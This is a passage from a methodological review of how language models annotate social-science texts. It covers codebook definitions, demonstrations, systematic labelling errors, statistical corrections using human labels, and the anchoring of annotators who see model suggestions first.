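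Halterman and Keith rewrote each codebook entry in a fixed format, with the label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what does and doesn't count, and an example of both. In the codebook on Pakistan, a violent clash between two groups is a riot, but a political crowd fighting the police is a violent political demonstration. The entry for riots therefore uses an angry mob that attacked police during a raid as its example of what doesn't count. The model receives all the entries at once because some only make sense together. For example, a drone strike looks like an assassination if the model can't see that drone assassinations have their own label.

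In one study, four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had limited ability to follow codebooks zero-shot. Retraining them on texts that people had labelled improved performance by up to 55%.

Two years later, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same three datasets to test what such a model follows. They swapped the definitions around, so that the definition of a riot might appear under the label *assassination*. A model that follows the codebook should then label a riot *assassination*. Mistral 7B followed the swapped definitions for only 11% of the American protest reports and gave the original label for 56%. For manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, followed the swapped definitions for 24.5% of a smaller sample of protest reports and gave the original label for 57%, but it never followed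 the swapped definitions for manifestos.

The test is deliberately odd, and a human coder might well ignore a definition of riots under the heading *assassination* too, because it looks like a typing error. The test also leaves the categories unchanged, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow a narrower or broader definition of the same word. The toxicity results suggest that models given such a definition do adjust in the right direction, though often not far enough.

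Mishra and colleagues also retrained two small models on each of the three datasets, which raised accuracy under the normal codebook every time. But under the swapped codebook, the retrained models gave the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often, and only one of the six became reliably better at following the definitions, by 2 points. The training had mostly taught them how coders had labelled such texts in the past, so if researchers later revise their codebook, a retrained model may keep applying the old one.

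Detailed rules can still improve labels a great deal. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on news reports of political events. Its labeling scheme separates actions that are described in almost the same words. For example, announcing a hunger strike against the security forces is labeled *threaten*, carrying it out is *protest*, and ending it after negotiations is *yield*. With the label names alone, macro-F1 averaged 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for easily confused labels raised it to 0.633. The same additions raised it only from 0.893 to 0.914 when the models just had to separate cooperation from conflict, a distinction that they, like most people, could apparently make without a codebook.

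However, reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels in a sample of 312 texts. The order of columns had a similar effect in the mutual fund studies. Researchers can check for this problem without gold labels by running the model on the same texts with the codebook in two orders, then having a person review the texts whose labels change.

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, likewise found that definitions help more in specialised fields than in general tasks, where models often rely on prior knowledge. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook with firmer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among their three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, with several scoring between 0.54 and 0.64. Model size also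 matters, as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

Improving a codebook requires some way to tell whether a change has helped. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised their prompts without any gold labels to check against. After at least four rounds, only nine had improved the accuracy of their labels.

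### What models learn from examples

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, examples with randomly chosen labels and found that performance barely fell. They concluded that the examples worked mainly by showing the models which labels were available, what the texts were like and how to format an answer, rather than which label went with which text. On this account, a model uses the examples to recognise a task it already knows, then labels texts according to its existing idea of that task.

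Later experiments found that wrong labels do harm under some conditions, so the result isn't general. But models seem to be strongly influenced by their existing ideas when a task is subjective. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) studied how models label emotions and moral values in Reddit comments. They gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o mini, 45 examples with shuffled labels to find out what each would answer from its existing ideas. They then gave the models the same examples with the real labels. Even then, all six did clearly worse than a much smaller model trained for the task.

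Majority voting may partly explain the models' poor performance. If three coders understand "anger" differently and the majority changes from one comment to the next, the combined labels follow no consistent rule, and a model may treat them as noise. Consistent with this, the models usually matched individual coders' labels better than the combined labels. The evidence is correlational, and Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that voting is only part of the explanation. For a subjective codebook, it still makes sense to take all the examples from one careful coder, or from a team that has discussed them.

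Mishra and colleagues found a much stronger effect when the examples closely resembled the text to be labelled. For each report of violence in Pakistan, a search program picked the 20 most similar reports from about 21,000 that people had labelled. Adding these to the codebook raised Mistral 7B's F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.704 to 0.806. Unlike macro-F1, these scores give common labels more weight. The gain was also large for manifestos but small or absent for American protests. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison.

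Giving each report the most common label among its 20 neighbours, without using a language model, achieved about 90% of Mistral's improvement. The language model added most when the neighbours' labels were divided.

The labels on these examples clearly mattered. When Mishra and colleagues swapped some of the definitions but left the examples alone, Mistral's F1 for the new labels was 0.370 on the Pakistan reports. When they changed the labels on the examples to match, it rose to 0.739. This is compatible with the earlier finding about random labels, because consistently changed labels give a model an alternative rule to follow and random ones don't. The result also means that a project that revises its definitions needs to relabel its examples.

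When a text is underspecified, the model can pick up a hallucinated assumption from similar examples as easily as a good rule. These experiments didn't test that risk. The posts most similar to the one about St Brendan's will be other complaints about long waits. If earlier coders guessed *public* for most of them, the model will probably do so too, and the new label will agree with the old ones.

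### Using a model's existing ideas to check human labels

A model's tendency to keep to its prior assumptions can be useful if the human labels are poor. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the text to be labelled, with its human label, among the examples in the prompt, and then asked the model to label that text. If the model gave a different label instead of copying the human one, the researchers took this as a sign that the human label was unreasonable, and used the model's label as a suggested correction.

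The idea is that a model will copy a label if it is plausible, even if the model would have chosen another. In tests on emotions in tweets, people agreed with GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini well beyond chance about which labels were unreasonable, and they preferred the two models' corrections to the original labels. They showed no such preference for labels GPT-4 produced in the ordinary way. The judges were six student researchers, all men in their twenties, which is a narrow group for deciding which emotion labels are reasonable.

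The benefit for later research is less certain. A small classifier trained on corrected labels scored 0.692 on the tweets, compared with 0.689 for the original labels and 0.613 for the model's own ordinary labels. But for the 0.692 result, the researchers had also corrected the labels used for scoring. When they corrected only the training labels, the score fell to 0.680. The method therefore seems better suited to flagging labels for a person to recheck than to replacing them automatically, and the researchers suggest showing doubtful texts to the annotator a second time.

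### When extra guidance helps or hurts

In *Semantic Span Annotation*, Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models had to mark passages in a document and label each one. The few-shot prompts contained the definitions and three fully marked documents. The table shows average F1 across the eight models, counting a passage as correct only if its start, end and label all matched exactly.

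| Task | Label names only | With definitions | Definitions and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in financial filings (139 labels) | 3.3 | 38.6 | 35.6 |
| Details of clinical trials (17 labels) | 20.2 | 27.1 | 31.7 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (28 labels) | 5.7 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| Personal data in business records (55 labels) | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| Personal data in financial documents (29 labels) | 36.6 | 33.9 | 33.2 |

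Definitions made the largest difference for the financial filings, whose labels are specialist accounting terms, raising Claude Opus 4.6's score from 8.8 to 57.5. For clinical trials, all eight models did best with examples, which show how much of a phrase to mark as well as what the label means. For personal data in financial documents, all eight did best with neither definitions nor examples. Names and addresses need little explanation, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that the definitions gave conflicting signals. With only 100 documents per task and no margins of error, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

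In that study, a language model drafted the definitions and the researchers checked them against each dataset's documentation. Their check may well have been essential, because unchecked definitions from a model's own knowledge barely helped with redefined words.

A definition can also make a model's labels less consistent. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions on the Stability*, Santos (2026) had Llama 3 8B judge 3,728 test sentences with no definition, with an extract from Bulgarian law and with Reddit's rule on hate. The average agreement between repeated labels fell from 95.8% with no definition to 93.4% with the law and 95.2% with the rule. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true answer, worsened from 0.104 to about 0.16 with either definition.

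These drops don't show that definitions are harmful in general. The repeated labels were random draws from a single set of probabilities, so they measure the model's confidence, not whether its answer would change if it were run again. Neither definition was the one used for the gold labels, so a model that correctly applied Bulgarian law could be marked wrong wherever the law and the gold labels differ.

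Examples failed most strikingly in *FLARE* (Madhavan, Antonie and Scott, 2025), which asked GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to sort 900 texts from a collection of election misinformation into six kinds of manipulation, such as "conspiracy" and "trolling". The model labelled each text six times per prompt, and the researchers counted the texts that got no usable label.

| Prompt | Texts with no usable label | Of which wrong format or invalid label |
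|---|---|---|
| One-line definitions ("zero-shot") | 13 | 0 |
| The same, with two examples per label ("few-shot") | 476 | 337 |
| Fuller definitions, guiding questions and one example per label | 44 | 0 |

The few-shot prompt failed about 37 times as often as the zero-shot one (the paper's figure of 38 comes from rounded percentages). Most of the failures were parsing errors, in which the program couldn't read the model's answer. Some occurred only because the model wrote "Classification:" before a valid label. A more tolerant program, or an interface that only accepts valid labels, would prevent these errors. The examples alone can't explain them, since the third prompt also had examples and produced no parsing errors.

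Some of the responses counted as failures may have been correct. None of the six labels covered a text without manipulation, yet some of the texts were harmless, including an announcement of research funding. The parsing errors include answers such as "None" and "Not Applicable", which would be correct for a harmless text. Madhavan and colleagues don't report how many such answers there were. Another text read only "[NAME] you too!", and with examples in the prompt the model replied that the text didn't contain enough information. The zero-shot prompt yielded a manipulation label for every text except 13 that drew no response under any prompt, so it must have yielded one for this fragment too. The zero-shot prompt was the most reliable by the study's measure, but it may have produced the most hallucinated assumptions.

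Most of the other studies have the same limitation, because their labels gave coders no way to record that a text leaves the matter open. Their gains in accuracy show that definitions and examples can correct a model's interpretation of a label, but not that the model makes fewer assumptions about missing facts. Researchers can test this by adding pairs of examples that differ only in the deciding fact, such as "Six hours at Kingsmead" with the label *cannot tell* and "Six hours at Kingsmead, our state hospital" with the label *public*. They can then calculate the rescue rate on gold-labelled texts that lack the fact, and the corruption rate on those that state it to check whether the new examples make the model abstain too often.

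## What the errors do to findings, and how to correct them

Researchers who annotate thousands of texts usually want a total or a comparison, such as whether one forum supports a policy more than another. Random errors partly cancel out in these figures, but errors from a repeated assumption add up.

### Random errors and repeated ones

Suppose two forums each have 1,000 posts about the parking charge, and 40% of the posts on each forum support it. A model mistakes sarcastic praise for sincere praise but makes no other errors. Sarcasm is more common on the first forum, so the model wrongly labels 200 posts there as supportive, compared with 50 on the second.

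| | True supporters | False supporters | Support according to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forum | 400 | 200 | 60% | 80% |
| Second forum | 400 | 50 | 45% | 95% |

The model has created a 15-point gap between two forums that don't differ, even though its overall accuracy is 87.5%, which many projects would accept. The gap is already nearly seven times its standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance. More data would make the false result look even more certain, because with 10,000 posts per forum the gap would still be 15 points but the standard error would be about a third as large.

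Suppose instead that the model mislabels a random 10% of posts on each forum. On each one, it misses 40 of the 400 supporters and wrongly adds 60 of the other 600 posts, so it counts 420 supporters on both and there is still no gap. If true support were 60% on one forum and 40% on the other, the model's labels would give 58% and 42%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) both distinguish random error, which mainly weakens the associations researchers are looking for, from systematic error, which can push a result in a particular direction.

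Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated the difference in pay. With the model's labels, remote jobs paid about 9% more than comparable non-remote jobs. After a correction based on a carefully checked sample, the difference was about 15%. The model had missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. It tended to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long posting, and long postings are usually for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

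Researchers often check a model by reading a sample of the texts it flagged, but that would not have caught this, because nearly all the postings it flagged as remote really were. The errors were among the much larger number it hadn't flagged. In these, the model overlooked mentions of remote work rather than hallucinating an assumption, but an assumption that is more common in one group biases a comparison in the same way.

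Wang and Song found such an uneven assumption when they tested celebrity names. When the text didn't give a person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied it from memory for 31% of people who had held public attention throughout the year, but for only 7% of those who had attracted it briefly. A dataset built this way would seem to contain more information about people with lasting fame, even if the texts contained equally little about both groups.

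### How often the conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often errors in labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 annotation tasks in published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with a model's. A hypothesis might be, for example, that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended it.

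The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. This risk is the average of two error rates, not the share of all hypotheses that led to a wrong conclusion. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time, for a combined error rate of 36%. Averaging 26% and 36% gives 31%.

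Baumann and colleagues also added random errors to the human labels until the labels' F1 matched a model's. For several models and tasks, the model's own errors led to more wrong conclusions than the random errors did. On one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% even though F1 was 0.93. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) similarly reports that models with similar headline performance can differ enough to affect scientific conclusions.

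The 31% isn't a reliable estimate for current research. All the models are now old, and their answers were limited to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Some results were also so close to the significance threshold that a few changed labels could move them across it, though errors were common well away from the threshold too. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably excluded many of the ambiguous texts on which a model is most likely to make an assumption.

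The study also shows how easily a researcher could manufacture a result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried.

### Correcting a total with human labels

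Researchers can remove the bias from a total without relabelling every text. People label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, and the researchers use the differences to adjust the model's total:

Corrected share = mean of M over all texts + mean of (H − M) over the sample

M is 1 if the model chose *supports* and 0 if it didn't, and H is the same for the human label.

Suppose people label 100 posts from the first forum. On about 20 of them, the model chose *supports* and the person didn't, so H − M is −1. On the other 80, H − M is 0. The mean difference is −0.20, and the corrected share is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. For the second forum, the corrected share is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, so the false gap disappears.

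A real sample would seldom match the forum so exactly. With 100 human labels per forum, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points for the first forum and 4 for the second. The human labels alone would give a margin of about 9 points for each. The model's labels are therefore still useful, especially where the model makes few errors.

Researchers have to calculate the correction separately for each group they compare. If they pooled the two samples, the average difference would be −0.125. Applying that to both forums would give 47.5% and 32.5%, leaving the 15-point gap unchanged.

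The correction also can't repair individual labels. It shows that about a third of the first forum's 600 *supports* labels are wrong, but not which ones, so it can't help a moderator decide whether to remove a particular post. It treats the human labels as correct, so if the human annotators miss the sarcasm too, H − M is 0 and the error remains.

This method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. A related method, design-based supervised learning, first uses the human labels to train a small program that improves on the model's labels, then corrects the remaining error. Both also work for regressions, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* demonstrates the software packages ppi_py and dsl, which implement them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts. But the margin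 of error depends mainly on the number of human labels, so 5% may be too few for a small collection and more than enough for a very large one.

When Baumann and colleagues tested methods of this kind, one reduced the false positive rate to about 5% with only 100 human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, left the rate at 30–38%. But the corrected estimates also missed more real differences, raising the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points, because a small human sample leaves a wide margin of error. On average, using 1,000 human labels and ignoring the model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. A project that can afford that many human labels and needs only a total may not need a model.

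### Choosing which texts people label

A random sample uses many human labels on texts that the model got right. Confidence-Driven Inference, which Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, introduced, directs them to texts where an error is more likely:

1. The model labels every text and states its confidence.
2. People label a first batch, and a small program learns to predict the model's errors from its confidence.
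3. Each remaining text gets a chance π of human labelling, which is higher if the program expects a larger error.
4. When calculating the total, researchers divide each human correction by π, so a text with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times.

For an average over n texts, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ [λMᵢ + (Hᵢ − λMᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where ξ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Dividing by π stops the choice of texts from biasing the result. If the model's labels are poor, λ can fall towards 0, which ignores them.

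Gligorić and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on polite requests, news headlines about global warming and political bias in news articles. With the model and 500 human labels, their five estimates were as precise as they would have been with 650 to 2,100 human labels alone. These gains are more encouraging than Baumann and colleagues' results, which cover thousands of hypotheses and 18 models, but they come from only five estimates and one main model.

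When people labeled the headlines, those with words such as "expert" or "proven" were less likely to be marked as agreeing that global warming is a serious concern. GPT-4o's labels alone gave the opposite result, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on this task than on the other two (kappa of 0.57).

The method saves the most labour when the model is less confident about the items it gets wrong, as it was in these tasks. With hallucinated assumptions, however, the model may be wrong and highly confident. If it reported 95% confidence for sincere and sarcastic posts alike, the method would do no better than a random sample at finding the sarcastic ones. If it were more confident about the sarcastic posts, people would label few of them, and each label would get a large weight in the estimate. The estimate would still be right on average, but it could vary more than one from a random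 sample.

### Keeping the probabilities

A researcher who records only the label *supports* treats a post with a 55% probability of support the same as one with a 95% probability. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) instead had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B state a probability for every label, and used those probabilities in their regressions. The models labelled news sentences, online comments and reports of protests.

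The probabilities gave more accurate regression results than single labels in five of nine combinations of model and dataset without human labels, and in all nine after a correction based on human labels. Errors fell by 3–21% with the simple correction and by 0.6–4% when a small program first learned from the human labels. For the news sentences, keeping the probabilities could reduce the number of human labels needed by about 6–12%.

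The probabilities help because they separate doubtful posts from clear ones, so the model's total already allows for some of the doubt. With single labels, the size of the correction depends on how many doubtful posts happen to fall in the human-labeled sample. The probabilities help little if the model is confident about posts it misreads, for example if it gives every sarcastic post a 95% probability of support.

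Wang and Li's figures also show that correction can make estimates less accurate. For the comments and protest reports, the uncorrected probabilities were closer to the full human results than the probabilities corrected with the trained program in five of six cases. The correction removes bias but adds chance variation from the few hundred human labels it uses. The bias in these cases was small, but a researcher needs some human labels to find that out.

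### Separating an unclear task from a poor model

After correcting a total, a project still needs to find out whether to change its model or its codebook. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose testing this by having a second pair of human annotators, who took no part in setting the gold labels, label a small sample using the model's instructions. If these annotators also depart from the gold labels, the task may be unclear.

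The method applies to ordered scales, such as a rating from 1 to 4. It distinguishes errors of one level, which may reflect an unclear boundary, from larger ones, which suggest a misunderstanding of the concept. For each type, with a human error rate h and a model error rate m, it calculates

Errors due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

and attributes the rest of m to the model. If people are off by one level on 20% of texts and the model is on 30%, the task accounts for 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 12 percentage points and the model for 18.

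Xu and colleagues applied this to four tasks in education, including rating how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the part of the error due to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as evidence that better models can't remove ambiguity in the task itself.

The formula itself produces some of that stability. If the model's error rate in the example fell from 30% to 20%, the part due to the task would fall only from 12 points to 10, whatever caused the improvement. The formula also uses only error rates, so if people and the model have equal rates, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, even if they never err on the same text. The human test for the main results used only 20 texts per task.

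Comparing the labels text by text is more informative. Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the human coders, and that models disagreed with one another more on those texts. They suggest using disagreement between models to find cases where the codebook needs improvement. Since models can make the same default assumption, a project should also check some texts on which they agree.

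### When people see the model's label first

All these corrections need human labels that are independent of the model's. Showing people the model's label and asking them to approve or change it affects their choices.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, workers applied 20 labels to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose, by majority, 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

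GPT-4's suggestions changed how accurate the model appeared and what the study found. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who saw its suggestions as text. The label for people who based their vaccine decision on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. Workers felt more confident with suggestions but weren't faster, though they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

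Some of the added labels may have been right. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, found that routine human annotators often missed about half of the cases for a label, and that a model caught some of them. One was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the human annotators hadn't labelled as evidence of a vegetarian speaker. Even that label rests on an assumption, since a meat-eater could say the same about a friend's meal. Experts might also resist suggestions better than the crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study, which used a subjective task and models that are now old.

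The effect could seriously distort a correction. Suppose people check the first forum's sample with the model's labels on screen and accept three-quarters of its false *supports* labels. The mean difference would be −0.05 instead of −0.20, and the "corrected" share would be 55%. *WhoSaidIt* avoids this by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made their own judgement. A project that does the same should use those first labels for the correction, even if annotators later change them.

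Other information can influence people too. In Farahat's study, a reader's judgements about remote work tracked pay about three times as strongly when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden. Farahat considers this suggestive rather than conclusive.

### An "insufficient information" label

The corrections above deal with errors after the model has made them, but a label such as *cannot tell* may prevent some of them. The best evidence from annotation with current models comes from Wang and Song, but all their annotation prompts offered the label, so the study can't show how many assumptions the label prevented.

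The rest of the prompt can discourage a model from using the label. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a celebrity's occupation from memory in 17% of the texts that didn't state it. This rose to 26% when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, and to 29% when it offered a bonus for specific labels. An instruction to be accurate can therefore increase these errors if the model's guess is true of the celebrity but not stated in the text.

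A reminder that the person might only share a name with a public figure reduced the rate to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. But the reminder also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at labelling gender when the text indicated it, from 86% to 78%. Replacing the name raised that accuracy to 100%. Neither change would help with an assumption that doesn't depend on a name, such as one about who runs St Brendan's.

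Researchers also have to decide what to do with the *cannot tell* labels. Suppose the model applies the label to the posts it had misread, 200 on the first forum and 50 on the second. If the researchers drop those posts, support is 400 of 800 (50%) on the first forum and 400 of 950 (42%) on the second. The false gap is still 8 points, because the unclear posts were mostly on one forum and none of them were supportive. It is safer to report a range, which is 40% to 60% on the first forum and 40% to 45% on the second, so the labels don't show a difference. Nakamura and colleagues likewise develop bounds that don't require a single true label for every text.

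### Several labels for one text

Another option is to let annotators choose every label that fits a reasonable reading. The parking post would get both *supports* and *opposes*. This also produces a range. The lower end counts posts labeled only *supports*, and the upper end counts all posts labeled *supports*, with or without other labels. Unlike *cannot tell*, this method records which readings are reasonable.

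Letting annotators choose more than one label shows whether they saw more than one reading. If each person gives a single label, and five choose *supports* while four choose *opposes*, all nine may have seen both readings, or each may have seen only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies models that rate other models' answers when several ratings can be correct. It shows that how researchers collect human ratings matters when they validate such a model, because the usual method reduces several people's ratings to one gold label.

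There is stronger evidence that people can label this way than that models can. Most of the crowd workers in the AmbiEnt study accepted readings they hadn't chosen, while GPT-4 seldom produced an acceptable full set of readings. Newer models may do better, but a model that considers only one reading will still return one label. A project can test this by running both versions of the prompt on texts that people have found ambiguous and counting how often the model returns every label those people accepted. It should include clear texts too, because a model that always lists every label would get a perfect score on the ambiguous texts.
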